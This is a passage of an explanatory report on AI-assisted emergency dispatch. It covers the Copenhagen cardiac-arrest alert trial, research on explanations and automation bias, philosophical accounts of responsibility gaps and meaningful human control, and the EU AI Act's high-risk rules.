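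Ignoring the alerts was not necessarily good policy. Obeying all of them would have meant about 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest recognised, and 2.7% more ambulances sent with lights and sirens. By the same reasoning as for the flood warning, that is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an unnecessary full response. Many people would accept that trade, at least while there were enough ambulances for everyone else. The designers had deliberately favoured sensitivity, but Zicari and colleagues could find no justification for the balance the designers chose. Without one, each dispatcher had to weigh missed arrests against unnecessary responses alone, during the call.

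### Would explanations have helped?

In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) used the Copenhagen system to compare two ways forward. Their group included two leaders of the Copenhagen project, and they developed the analysis from four workshops.

In the first scenario, the system stays unexplained, so the case for using it would rest entirely on its performance. The developers would need to show that it works for every dialect and accent in Denmark, and the software should ideally make no prediction when it can't interpret what the caller says. Dispatchers would need training on the evidence and the error rates. Amann and colleagues point out that a trial can succeed only if dispatchers act on the alerts, but dispatchers have no proof before the trial that they should. They also think an unexplained alert is hardly decision support, because it takes over part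 of the decision. The dispatcher can obey or ignore it but can't weigh it against what the caller has said.

In the second scenario, a method such as LIME highlights the phrases that contributed most to the alert. The dispatcher might realize that a remark they had dismissed could be important, or that the alert rests on something trivial. Amann and colleagues expect such explanations to increase trust. They add that developers would have to check the explanations for accuracy, and that dispatchers would need to be able to understand them at a glance. They oppose legally requiring explanations for every system.

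The second scenario is hypothetical, and nobody has tested it in Copenhagen. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that no empirical study has investigated why the dispatchers disregarded the alerts. She considers the lack of explanation a plausible cause, alongside poor training and the number of false alarms. Amann and colleagues overstate the problem somewhat when they write that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on the alerts, since dispatchers recognised 93% of the real cardiac arrests for which they saw an alert. The trial supports the narrower claim that the alerts seldom changed what a dispatcher was already going to do.

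Highlighted phrases would improve on that only if they helped dispatchers tell the 54 missed arrests from the 1,519 false alarms. *When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) describes mistakes that suggest this would be hard. In 28% of the false alarms, the caller had reported that the patient was unconscious. Highlighting "unconscious" would explain the alert faithfully and make medical sense, but the alert would still be wrong. In another 13%, the patient had been dead for some time, which the dispatcher would usually know from the call. When the model missed an arrest, the screen showed no alert, so there would be no explanation either. Callers had described a completely different condition in 31% of those calls, and 23% involved a language barrier.

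Highlighting could still expose some errors. If the speech network had transcribed an English sentence as Danish words about breathing, a dispatcher who had just heard the sentence would immediately see that the highlighted words were wrong. A live transcript might expose such errors just as well as LIME, and more simply.

A dispatcher can also check an alert more directly by asking the caller, but accounts of the trial differ on whether the protocol required this. According to the trial paper, dispatchers who heeded an alert were to send an ambulance and a physician at once, while Zicari and colleagues say they were to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Asking again sounds better, but it has limits. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had already asked about breathing in 93% of the calls where they missed an arrest that the model flagged. Some of the answers were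 probably misleading, because bystanders can easily mistake the gasps after an arrest for normal breathing. This would also help explain why dispatchers were more likely to miss witnessed arrests. An alert that prompted the dispatcher to ask how the breathing sounded might help more than one that listed suspicious words.

### A Swedish trial with better compliance

The scoping review *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings* (2026) notes that trials like the one in Copenhagen are uncommon. The closest comparison is *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial at two Swedish centres, though it dealt with a different problem. When two or more low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free, the dispatcher had to choose who should get it. In half of these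 situations, the screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk.

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the model marked 80.9% of the time. When they couldn't see the model's choice, they chose the same patient 54.0% of the time. The model used 2,367 variables, including words from the nurses' notes, so it was hardly more transparent than the Danish system, although dispatchers could click for more information about the assessment. Evidently, people will sometimes follow advice even when they can't trace how it was produced.

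The circumstances were much more favorable to the software than in Copenhagen. The dispatcher pressed a button to request the comparison, so no alert interrupted a call. One of the patients would get the ambulance either way, so following the advice didn't use an extra one. A wrong suggestion was also less obvious because both patients needed help.

The advice also seems to have improved decisions. The researchers judged each choice by a standard score based on the patient's vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, which the ambulance crew measured on arrival. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the worst score in 68.3% of situations with advice and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have done so in 55.7%. The improvement is barely statistically significant (P = 0.047), and the team says that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing measurements could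 determine whether it is significant at all. They also stopped after 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500, partly so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis.

The trial included something close to a simple explanation, because the mark was red when the model was more confident and orange when it was less so. Red recommendations picked out the sickest patient 78.5% of the time and orange ones 67.4%, so the colour was a useful signal of when to trust the model. Dispatchers made little or no use of it, following red recommendations in 81.7% of cases and orange ones in 80.3%.

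The dispatchers' own judgement did not improve on the model's either. If they had always followed the model, they would have chosen correctly in an estimated 72.2% of situations. However, the trial left out the situations where a dispatcher would have had the most to contribute. Before asking for a comparison, dispatchers excluded cases that should be decided on other facts, such as when a patient was lying outdoors in the cold or already had a nurse with them.

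### Experiments on explanations and wrong advice

In laboratory experiments, researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can measure separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. Dispatch trials mix the two together. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave people three tasks at which an AI system was about as accurate as they were. People working with the system did better than either did alone, but adding explanations didn't increase this gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

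If the same happened in Copenhagen, explanations would increase compliance, as Amann and colleagues say, but dispatchers would accept more false alarms along with the real ones. An agency could get the same effect by ordering dispatchers to follow more alerts, which would be cheaper and make the trade-off more explicit. Bansal and colleagues also note that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only where the AI outperformed both people working alone and people working with it. In such cases, almost anything that makes people defer to the system will improve the results.

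Clinicians have also been misled by faulty AI advice, even when it came with explanations. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanatory heat maps. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. With heat maps that could have exposed the bias, the loss was 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

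Simple models don't necessarily help people catch errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much information to take in. This counts against the argument that agencies should prefer interpretable models, although the study tested untrained people, not staff who use the same short rule every day.

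Explanations are more useful when they make the AI's answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. For hard mazes, an explanation that showed the route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because following the marked route is much quicker than solving the maze. A highlighted phrase in an emergency call shows the dispatcher why the score rose, but it doesn't let them check whether the patient's heart has stopped.

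*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the largest summary of such experiments and combines results from 106 studies. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were stronger than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was stronger. Explanations from the system made no significant difference. The Swedish trial fits this pattern, with 62.5% for dispatchers alone, 68.3% for the combination and an estimated 72.2% for the model. Most of the 106 studies used tasks with little at stake, so the trial adds some evidence that the pattern also holds in a real dispatch centre.

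### Automation bias

Copenhagen's dispatchers seem to have relied on their system too little. Automation bias is the opposite error.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, showed that people can rely too heavily on a computer aid. Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. The instruments showed the event equally clearly to both groups. Many students also followed the aid when its advice contradicted the instruments.

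Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Training in AI doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered checking a language model's output. Doctors who got advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%, against 85% for those who got sound advice.

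The Copenhagen trial can't show whether dispatchers became less vigilant, and so missed cardiac arrests, when the system gave no alert. It randomised only calls that the model had flagged, so the comparison excluded the roughly 15% of arrests that the model missed. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests during the trial, compared with 72.5% in 2014, which is mildly reassuring, but much else could have changed in between. Measuring the effect properly would require switching the whole system off for randomly chosen calls or shifts.

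Some designs make people less inclined to defer to AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) made some of their 199 participants decide before they saw the AI's advice, or wait for it. These participants accepted wrong advice less often than people who only got an explanation, though they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. There is no time for a delay in a cardiac arrest call, but one would be feasible on the Seattle nurse line, where a dispatcher could choose a destination for the caller before the software showed its suggestion.

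### Do rules requiring human oversight work?

Many governments respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to review its output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that the evidence contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice, and they often override it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Explanations haven't reliably fixed this. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because requiring human review makes a flawed system look acceptable. Agencies then adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to defend on their merits, and they can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

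He would require the agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The usual reply is that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the system and the situation, enough self-control to act on that knowledge, and the right intentions. In practice, the agency has to give overseers time, information and authority. The reviewers who cancelled the false gun alert in Baltimore County had all three.

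Copenhagen's dispatchers were allowed to ignore an alert and could question the caller. But they had only seconds to decide, they didn't know how confident the model was, and they seldom found out whether an alert had been right. Better feedback and fewer false alarms would give them a fairer test. The Swedish dispatchers had a minute or two and could consult the nurses who had spoken to the patients, but departing from the model's advice still seems to have made their choices slightly worse on average. Good conditions are therefore not enough if the person has no relevant information that the system lacks.

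This is a problem for anyone who wants human control for its own sake. Zicari and colleagues observe that letting dispatchers ignore correct alerts will probably lead to more deaths than requiring them to follow every alert, and Amann and colleagues suggest that patients might do better if dispatchers had no part in the detection decision. Neither group recommends removing the dispatchers. The 2019 study opposed letting the model send ambulances on its own, because almost four in five of its alerts were false. A compromise would be to send an ambulance on every alert and let the dispatcher recall it after questioning the caller. In the trial, this would have meant at most about three extra full responses a day. The dispatcher would have been correcting false alarms, and the 2014 recordings suggest that this is where a person can help most.

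An agency can meet Green's demand for evidence by measuring how well its staff oversee a system. Airports test screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage and counting how many the screeners catch. A dispatch centre could replay recorded calls with known outcomes during training, add some wrong alerts and leave out some right ones, and record how often each dispatcher noticed the errors.

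## Who is morally responsible when an automated system causes harm?

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. Suppose the hypothetical county's flood system misses a flood and a man drowns in his cellar. People would normally excuse the duty officer if the system decided by itself while she was asleep, because she had little control, or if the software had filled in a broken gauge's readings and shown her nothing unusual, because she had little knowledge of the problem. Her ignorance would be a much weaker excuse if a colleague had warned her about the gauge beforehand, because she could have avoided it.

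Learning systems make both conditions harder to meet. Nobody writes the rule behind a particular output, and the engineers often can't predict what the system will do with an unfamiliar input. Philosophers disagree about whether this means nobody is to blame for some harms.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. The user's responsibility depends on being able to predict how the candle will behave.

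He then describes a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The lift has no defect in the usual sense, since making mistakes is part of how it learns. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
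2. Some machines change their own rules during use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control everything they do.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of what these machines do.
4. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
5. Society will therefore face harms for which it can't justly hold anyone responsible.

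Matthias argues that it is often impossible to solve this problem by having a person check each output. One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. The software would be unnecessary if an expert were available to check every machine. The New Orleans call agent is similar because, according to the agency, it answers only when every operator is busy. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with X-ray software designed to work without trained readers. They argue that a clinician who reviews the output remains accountable for it, but that accountability becomes unclear when nobody reviews it.

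The second premise is weaker for many public safety systems, which don't keep learning while in use. The designers of Copenhagen's software knew from tests that it would miss about 15 in 100 cardiac arrests, though nobody could have predicted which ones. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, because a statistic can't guarantee that a particular error won't happen.

An agency can, it seems, be to blame for an automated system's error even if it couldn't have predicted that particular error. A driver who often runs red lights can't predict which one will lead to a crash, but is still to blame when one does. An agency that deploys a system with a known error rate also takes a risk with other people's safety. Unlike the driver's risk, the agency's may be justified, for instance because overworked call-takers would miss even more cardiac arrests without the system. In that case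 nobody may be to blame for a missed cardiac arrest, but only because nobody did anything wrong, as with many accidents that involve no computer.

### Is the gap real, and would it matter?

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He sees responsibility as a set of practices that can adapt to new technology. Besides blaming people, we ask them for reasons, expect them to make amends and change how far we trust them. His argument is convincing when a family wants to know why no ambulance came, but less so when they want to know who deserves their anger.

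Peter Königs is more cautious in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He asks those who worry about responsibility gaps to say exactly when such gaps occur and why they would be bad. If an agency compensates the victims and repairs the system, it isn't obvious what is lost when nobody deserves blame.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes several problems that gaps in responsibility can cause. People who can easily escape blame have less reason to be careful, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and public anger may settle on a scapegoat. The paper supports these behavioral predictions with argument rather than measurements.

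They also criticise an earlier defence of such gaps by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if everybody took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, provided its failure rate is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this lets engineers decide what counts as good enough, and therefore whether engineers are to blame. The county's flood threshold illustrates their point, since no engineer can work out from the river data how much disruption a valley should tolerate.

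### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has run together four problems. The definitions below follow theirs, with examples from emergency services.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone involved in a missed flood has a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | A dispatcher can't tell a family why a call got a low priority |
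| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their conduct to a public body | A chief can't answer the council because a contractor holds the records |
| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | The vendor expects the agency to test a tool, and the agency assumes the vendor has done it |

Only the first of these gaps is the one Matthias described. The others can occur even with software that doesn't learn. Seattle's council couldn't find out how long nurse-line callers waited because the fire department had stopped tracking them, and a fully interpretable model would not have changed that. Seattle also had something like a gap in active responsibility when a technology officer recommended precautions in 2019 and the recommendations apparently had little effect.

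Better explanations of the software mainly help with the second and third gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that an explanation is not enough to settle blame and not always necessary. An explanation produced months after the harm doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen it. A manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour may be to blame for a crash that nobody can explain. Compensation schemes also solve only part of the problem, because an agency that can easily afford to pay for its mistakes may go on making them.

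### Many hands

Public organisations struggled to place blame long before they used AI. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it's hard to say which of them is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and added three other barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit these barriers for machine learning. An error rate can easily become the same kind of excuse as bugs. No detector is perfect, but a particular false alarm may still have been avoidable.

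In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) argues that investigators often give up too early on holding individuals responsible. Describing the outcome more narrowly can help. Perhaps no single person caused the deaths in a flooded valley, but somebody decided that filled-in gauge readings should look like real ones. Investigators also shouldn't accept ignorance as an excuse for familiar kinds of failure. An executive who took no precautions against a familiar kind of mistake can be at fault even if they didn't foresee a particular worker making it.

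Even then, the harm may be out of proportion to the faults that investigators find. Five people may each make a small slip and together leave a valley without a warning. Thompson proposes looking ahead and appointing particular people to oversee the organisation's design and correct it. If they neglect the job, it will be clear whom to blame for the neglect. He criticises the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 for refusing to single out individuals. Its main finding, a "failure of imagination", makes it hard to tell whose job should be redesigned.

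### The moral crumple zone

People can also be too quick to blame one person. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft, and the crew failed to recover in the four minutes before it hit the water. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. But Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in highly automated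 planes, which gave them little practice flying by hand.

The certification rules made the pilots look even more at fault. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even if people are bad at such handovers. A failed handover is therefore treated as the pilot's failure.

Elish allows that operators in these cases may have made mistakes. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but they couldn't read the water level directly and relied on a misleading substitute. Her few famous accidents can't show how often crumple zones form, and she includes a counterexample. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and reports blamed the machine, not its technicians. The public learned of those accidents only after months of inquiries, and the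 technicians could not see the fault. She expects crumple zones to form when an accident is publicized immediately and the operator seems to have been able to prevent it.

Emergency dispatch often meets both conditions. Seattle's fire chief told the council that the dispatcher, not the AI, decides whether to transfer a call. This may reassure callers, but it would also make the dispatcher the obvious person to blame if a bad prompt led to a death.

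A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking turned off while that software drove. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also examine the roles of Uber, which chose to test an unfinished system on public roads, and the Arizona authorities, who allowed the testing because they wanted to attract technology companies.

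### Meaningful human control

For blame to reach the right people, someone must be in a position to deserve it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have demanded "meaningful human control" over them, often without defining the phrase. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control, which they think could apply well beyond weapons.

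**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change if they did. "System" here includes the people and procedures around the software. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers as long as the wolves stood in snow, but it wasn't tracking wolves. Designers can make tracking easier by simplifying the environment, for example by giving driverless cars their own lanes. New Orleans does something similar when it limits its call agent to the area around a known crash.

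**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be barely in control at the moment of the crash, but the blame traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

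The same person should meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one part, so a responsibility gap remains. A vendor and a dispatch centre could easily split knowledge and responsibility in the same way.

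On this account, meaningful control doesn't require a person to approve every action. A flood system that acts alone at night could be under meaningful control if a manager understood its weaknesses and had agreed to answer for it, while a dispatcher who approves every suggestion by reflex may not provide such control.

The tracking condition is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. Seattle's department wants to spare its crews minor calls, and a caller in pain wants an ambulance. Prompts that respond well to the department's reason may respond badly to the caller's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about which reasons count, and that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose.

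### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a sufficiently senior person could agree beforehand to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A fire chief could make the same promise before letting software send warnings. The proposal has some merit, because a person who chooses to settle an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result.

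But agreeing to take blame doesn't make a person blameworthy. If a chief took every reasonable precaution and a flood still came without warning, punishing her would mean punishing someone who did nothing wrong, even if she had volunteered. Maximilian Kiener rejects the proposal in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) and defends a milder one, that people can make themselves answerable for a harm, before or after it happens, meaning they owe others a response to it. This would help more with the second and third of the four gaps than with the first.

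Such promises can also mean little. Thompson observes that a political leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for others who contributed often ends at that point. A promise made in advance means more if it comes with powers, such as the right to see test results and to switch the system off. The chief would then have real control, and could deserve blame for failing to use it.

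### A formula for sharing responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern tried to measure how responsible each person is in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Their degree of responsibility for someone whose act helped to cause an outcome is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the fewest other changes to the situation that would make the person's act decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before any one voter's choice decided the result, so each of the 11 has a score of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority is already decisive and scores 1.

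Suppose two reviewers check each weapon alert, and police go if either confirms it. If both confirm it, neither decision was decisive, but each would have been if the other reviewer had said no. The number of changes needed, k, is therefore 1, and each reviewer scores 1/2. If police go only when both confirm, either reviewer could have stopped them by saying no, so k is 0 and each scores 1. The scores aren't shares of a fixed total, so two people can both be fully responsible.

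This fits the intuition that someone with a veto has more to answer for. But under the first rule, ten reviewers who all confirm would score only 1/10 each, although each did the same thing as the two reviewers. An agency could lower everybody's score by adding reviewers, so the formula quantifies the problem of many hands but doesn't solve it.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person would expect to have, given that person's beliefs. Under the first rule, if a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that the other will also confirm, the reviewer's degree of blame is 0.75, the average of 1/2 and 1. An inquiry could instead use what the reviewer should have believed, but it would have to decide for itself what that was.

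The responsibility score leaves out negligence, so a reviewer who glanced at the picture for a second gets the same score as one who studied it carefully and made an honest mistake. It also leaves out the duties of a role, so a trained reviewer scores no higher than a passer-by whose judgment was equally decisive. The score would be the same if the gun were real and the reviewers deserved praise rather than blame.

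### Can software have intentions, or give an account of itself?

Some researchers apply the same questions to the software. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis (Cano Córdoba, 2025), proposes a method for checking an autonomous system's past behaviour for evidence of intention. The method uses three probabilities of the harmful event: the lowest the system could have achieved (P_min), the highest it could have achieved (P_max), and the one that resulted from how it actually chose its actions (P).

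agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

For instance, software that positions ambulances might be able to set the chance of a late arrival in one district anywhere from 10% to 60%. If its choices produce a 50% chance, its agency is 0.5 and its intention quotient is 0.8. It had a lot of influence over the outcome, and its choices were close to those of software designed to make ambulances late. If the range were only 40% to 45% and its choices produced 45%, the quotient would be 1, but this would mean very little because its agency would be only 0.05. The method also generates similar situations to check whether the pattern persists.

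"Intention" here means a pattern of choices. Software that saves fuel by keeping ambulances in the centre could score 0.8 even if nothing in it represents lateness. The score would then be a good reason to ask the designers what they had rewarded the software for doing. Calculating the score also requires a realistic model of the town and its emergencies, which many agencies would struggle to build.

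In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) want software agents that can give accounts of their actions and demand them from others. After a false flood warning, a county's alerting agent might ask the forecasting agent for its reasons and learn that a gauge had failed. It could then ask how the forecasting agent filled in the missing readings, and require it to mark filled-in readings in future. This would be useful where several vendors' products work together and no person sees the whole chain. The idea is still a research agenda, and the agents would have to record the relevant information before anyone asked for it.

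People who expect to answer for their decisions can become too cautious. Cranefield and Oren expect rational software to avoid this problem, but whether it does depends on the penalties. If an agent lost authority only for missing floods, the rational response would be to send far more warnings. An agent's account also couldn't replace a person's, because the council would still need to ask somebody why the county had given the agent that authority.

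### The Baltimore County alert

The false gun alert at Kenwood High School is a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap. Nobody could have predicted that the detector would mistake that crisp packet for a gun, but everyone involved knew that it would sometimes be wrong. The reviewers caught the mistake, and the harm came from what people did with the alert afterwards.

The formula doesn't help much to decide which of them to blame. If the principal hadn't called the school's police officer, or the officer hadn't called the precinct, police would presumably not have come, so each was decisive and scores 1. Whoever decided that principals should receive unreviewed alerts also scores 1. So does Taki Allen, because there would have been no alert if he hadn't been eating crisps outside the school. To distinguish him from the others, an inquiry needs to ask what each person had a duty to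 do.

The concept of meaningful human control identifies the failure more precisely. Three qualified people had concluded that there was no gun, but the police response didn't change, so the arrangement as a whole failed the tracking condition even though the review within it worked. Whether it met the tracing condition is harder to judge. The security staff understood the alerts and their own part in reviewing them, but it isn't clear that anyone had the job of making sure a cancellation reached everybody who had seen the alert.

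The principal is a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because the school system's second account moved some of the blame from its own procedure to her. She had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since she had been sent the cancellation and could probably have settled the matter by calling the security office. It's reasonable to think she should have checked. But she was under great pressure to act, and the people who designed the procedure had months to think about that pressure, so they seem to deserve more of the blame. The published remedies retrain staff but, unlike Thompson's proposal, don't name anyone to oversee who receives the alerts.

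## What does the law require, and who is liable?

A court can order somebody to pay for a harm, or to give reasons for a decision, without finding anyone morally to blame. The European Union has written detailed rules on both for AI systems, but many of those that matter to emergency services don't apply yet. The United States has no comparable federal law for a city's 911 centre. People harmed there depend mainly on lawsuits, and legal immunities stop many of them early.

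### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Apart from AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in *Annex III*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The list includes software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or decides who gets them first. It also includes five police uses: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, detecting lies, judging the reliability of evidence, assessing someone's risk of offending, and profiling people during investigations. Facial recognition that identifies people at a distance is listed separately.

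The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples for emergency services.

| Purpose of the system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Sorting emergency calls by urgency | Yes |
| Listening to live calls and helping the call-taker spot life-threatening emergencies | Yes |
| Recommending how to allocate crews during a wildfire | Yes |
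| Transcribing calls and picking out keywords | No |
| Predicting floods or the spread of a fire, with no link to dispatch | No |

The second example describes Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software almost exactly. Seattle's nurse-line prompts would probably be high-risk too if the city were in the EU.

A vendor can't avoid the high-risk label just by adding a human reviewer. It can claim an exemption if the system performs a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people, and the reviewer's role may matter to that claim. In the European Commission's examples, wildfire software that recommends staff allocations is high-risk even though it only supports staff. Software that helps decide where to place firefighters before a likely fire is exempt, because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm its work. A commander could confirm the output of both in the same way, so the line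 is hard to draw and vendors have a good reason to describe their products as preparatory.

The list classifies systems by purpose, so a system with a lot of autonomy can fall outside it. The hypothetical county's flood system sends alerts to a whole valley without human approval, but it seems to fall outside the list because it warns the public and doesn't dispatch crews. A weapon detector that alerts school staff, who then decide whether to call the police, is probably not covered either. The draft is stricter about combinations of software. If several modules or AI agents together serve a listed purpose, they count as one high-risk system, even if each would be exempt by itself.

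### What vendors and agencies owe

The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and give the agency instructions that include its limitations. The vendor must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Vendors of emergency call software check their own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently involve an outside assessor.

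*Article 26*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, lists the agency's duties. An agency must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, report serious incidents and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A public authority can't use a system that is missing from the EU's register. It also has to tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them, which Seattle's fire department did not do. Another article requires public bodies to assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system.

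These duties only partly meet Ben Green's demand for evidence that oversight works, because the Act requires suitable overseers but does not require a trial to check whether they improve decisions. A centre with well-qualified staff could meet most of the Act's conditions and still find, as Copenhagen did, that alerts make no clear difference.

Some duties are lighter for police. They don't have to share sensitive operational data when they report a problem, and a separate data protection law governs what they tell the people concerned. Each member state also decides whether and how much it can fine its public authorities, so in some countries an agency may face no fine for breaking these rules.

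### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them shortly before that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start for listed uses to 2 December 2027. If a system is already on the market by then, its vendors and users have to comply only after a significant change in its design or, if it is meant for public authorities, by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

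A vendor that sold one unit before the 2027 date can keep selling the same design on these terms. This rewards vendors for selling early and then leaving the design unchanged. It isn't clear whether retraining a model on a winter's new data would count as a significant change, although it could easily alter who gets an ambulance.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A vendor that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

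### The right to an explanation

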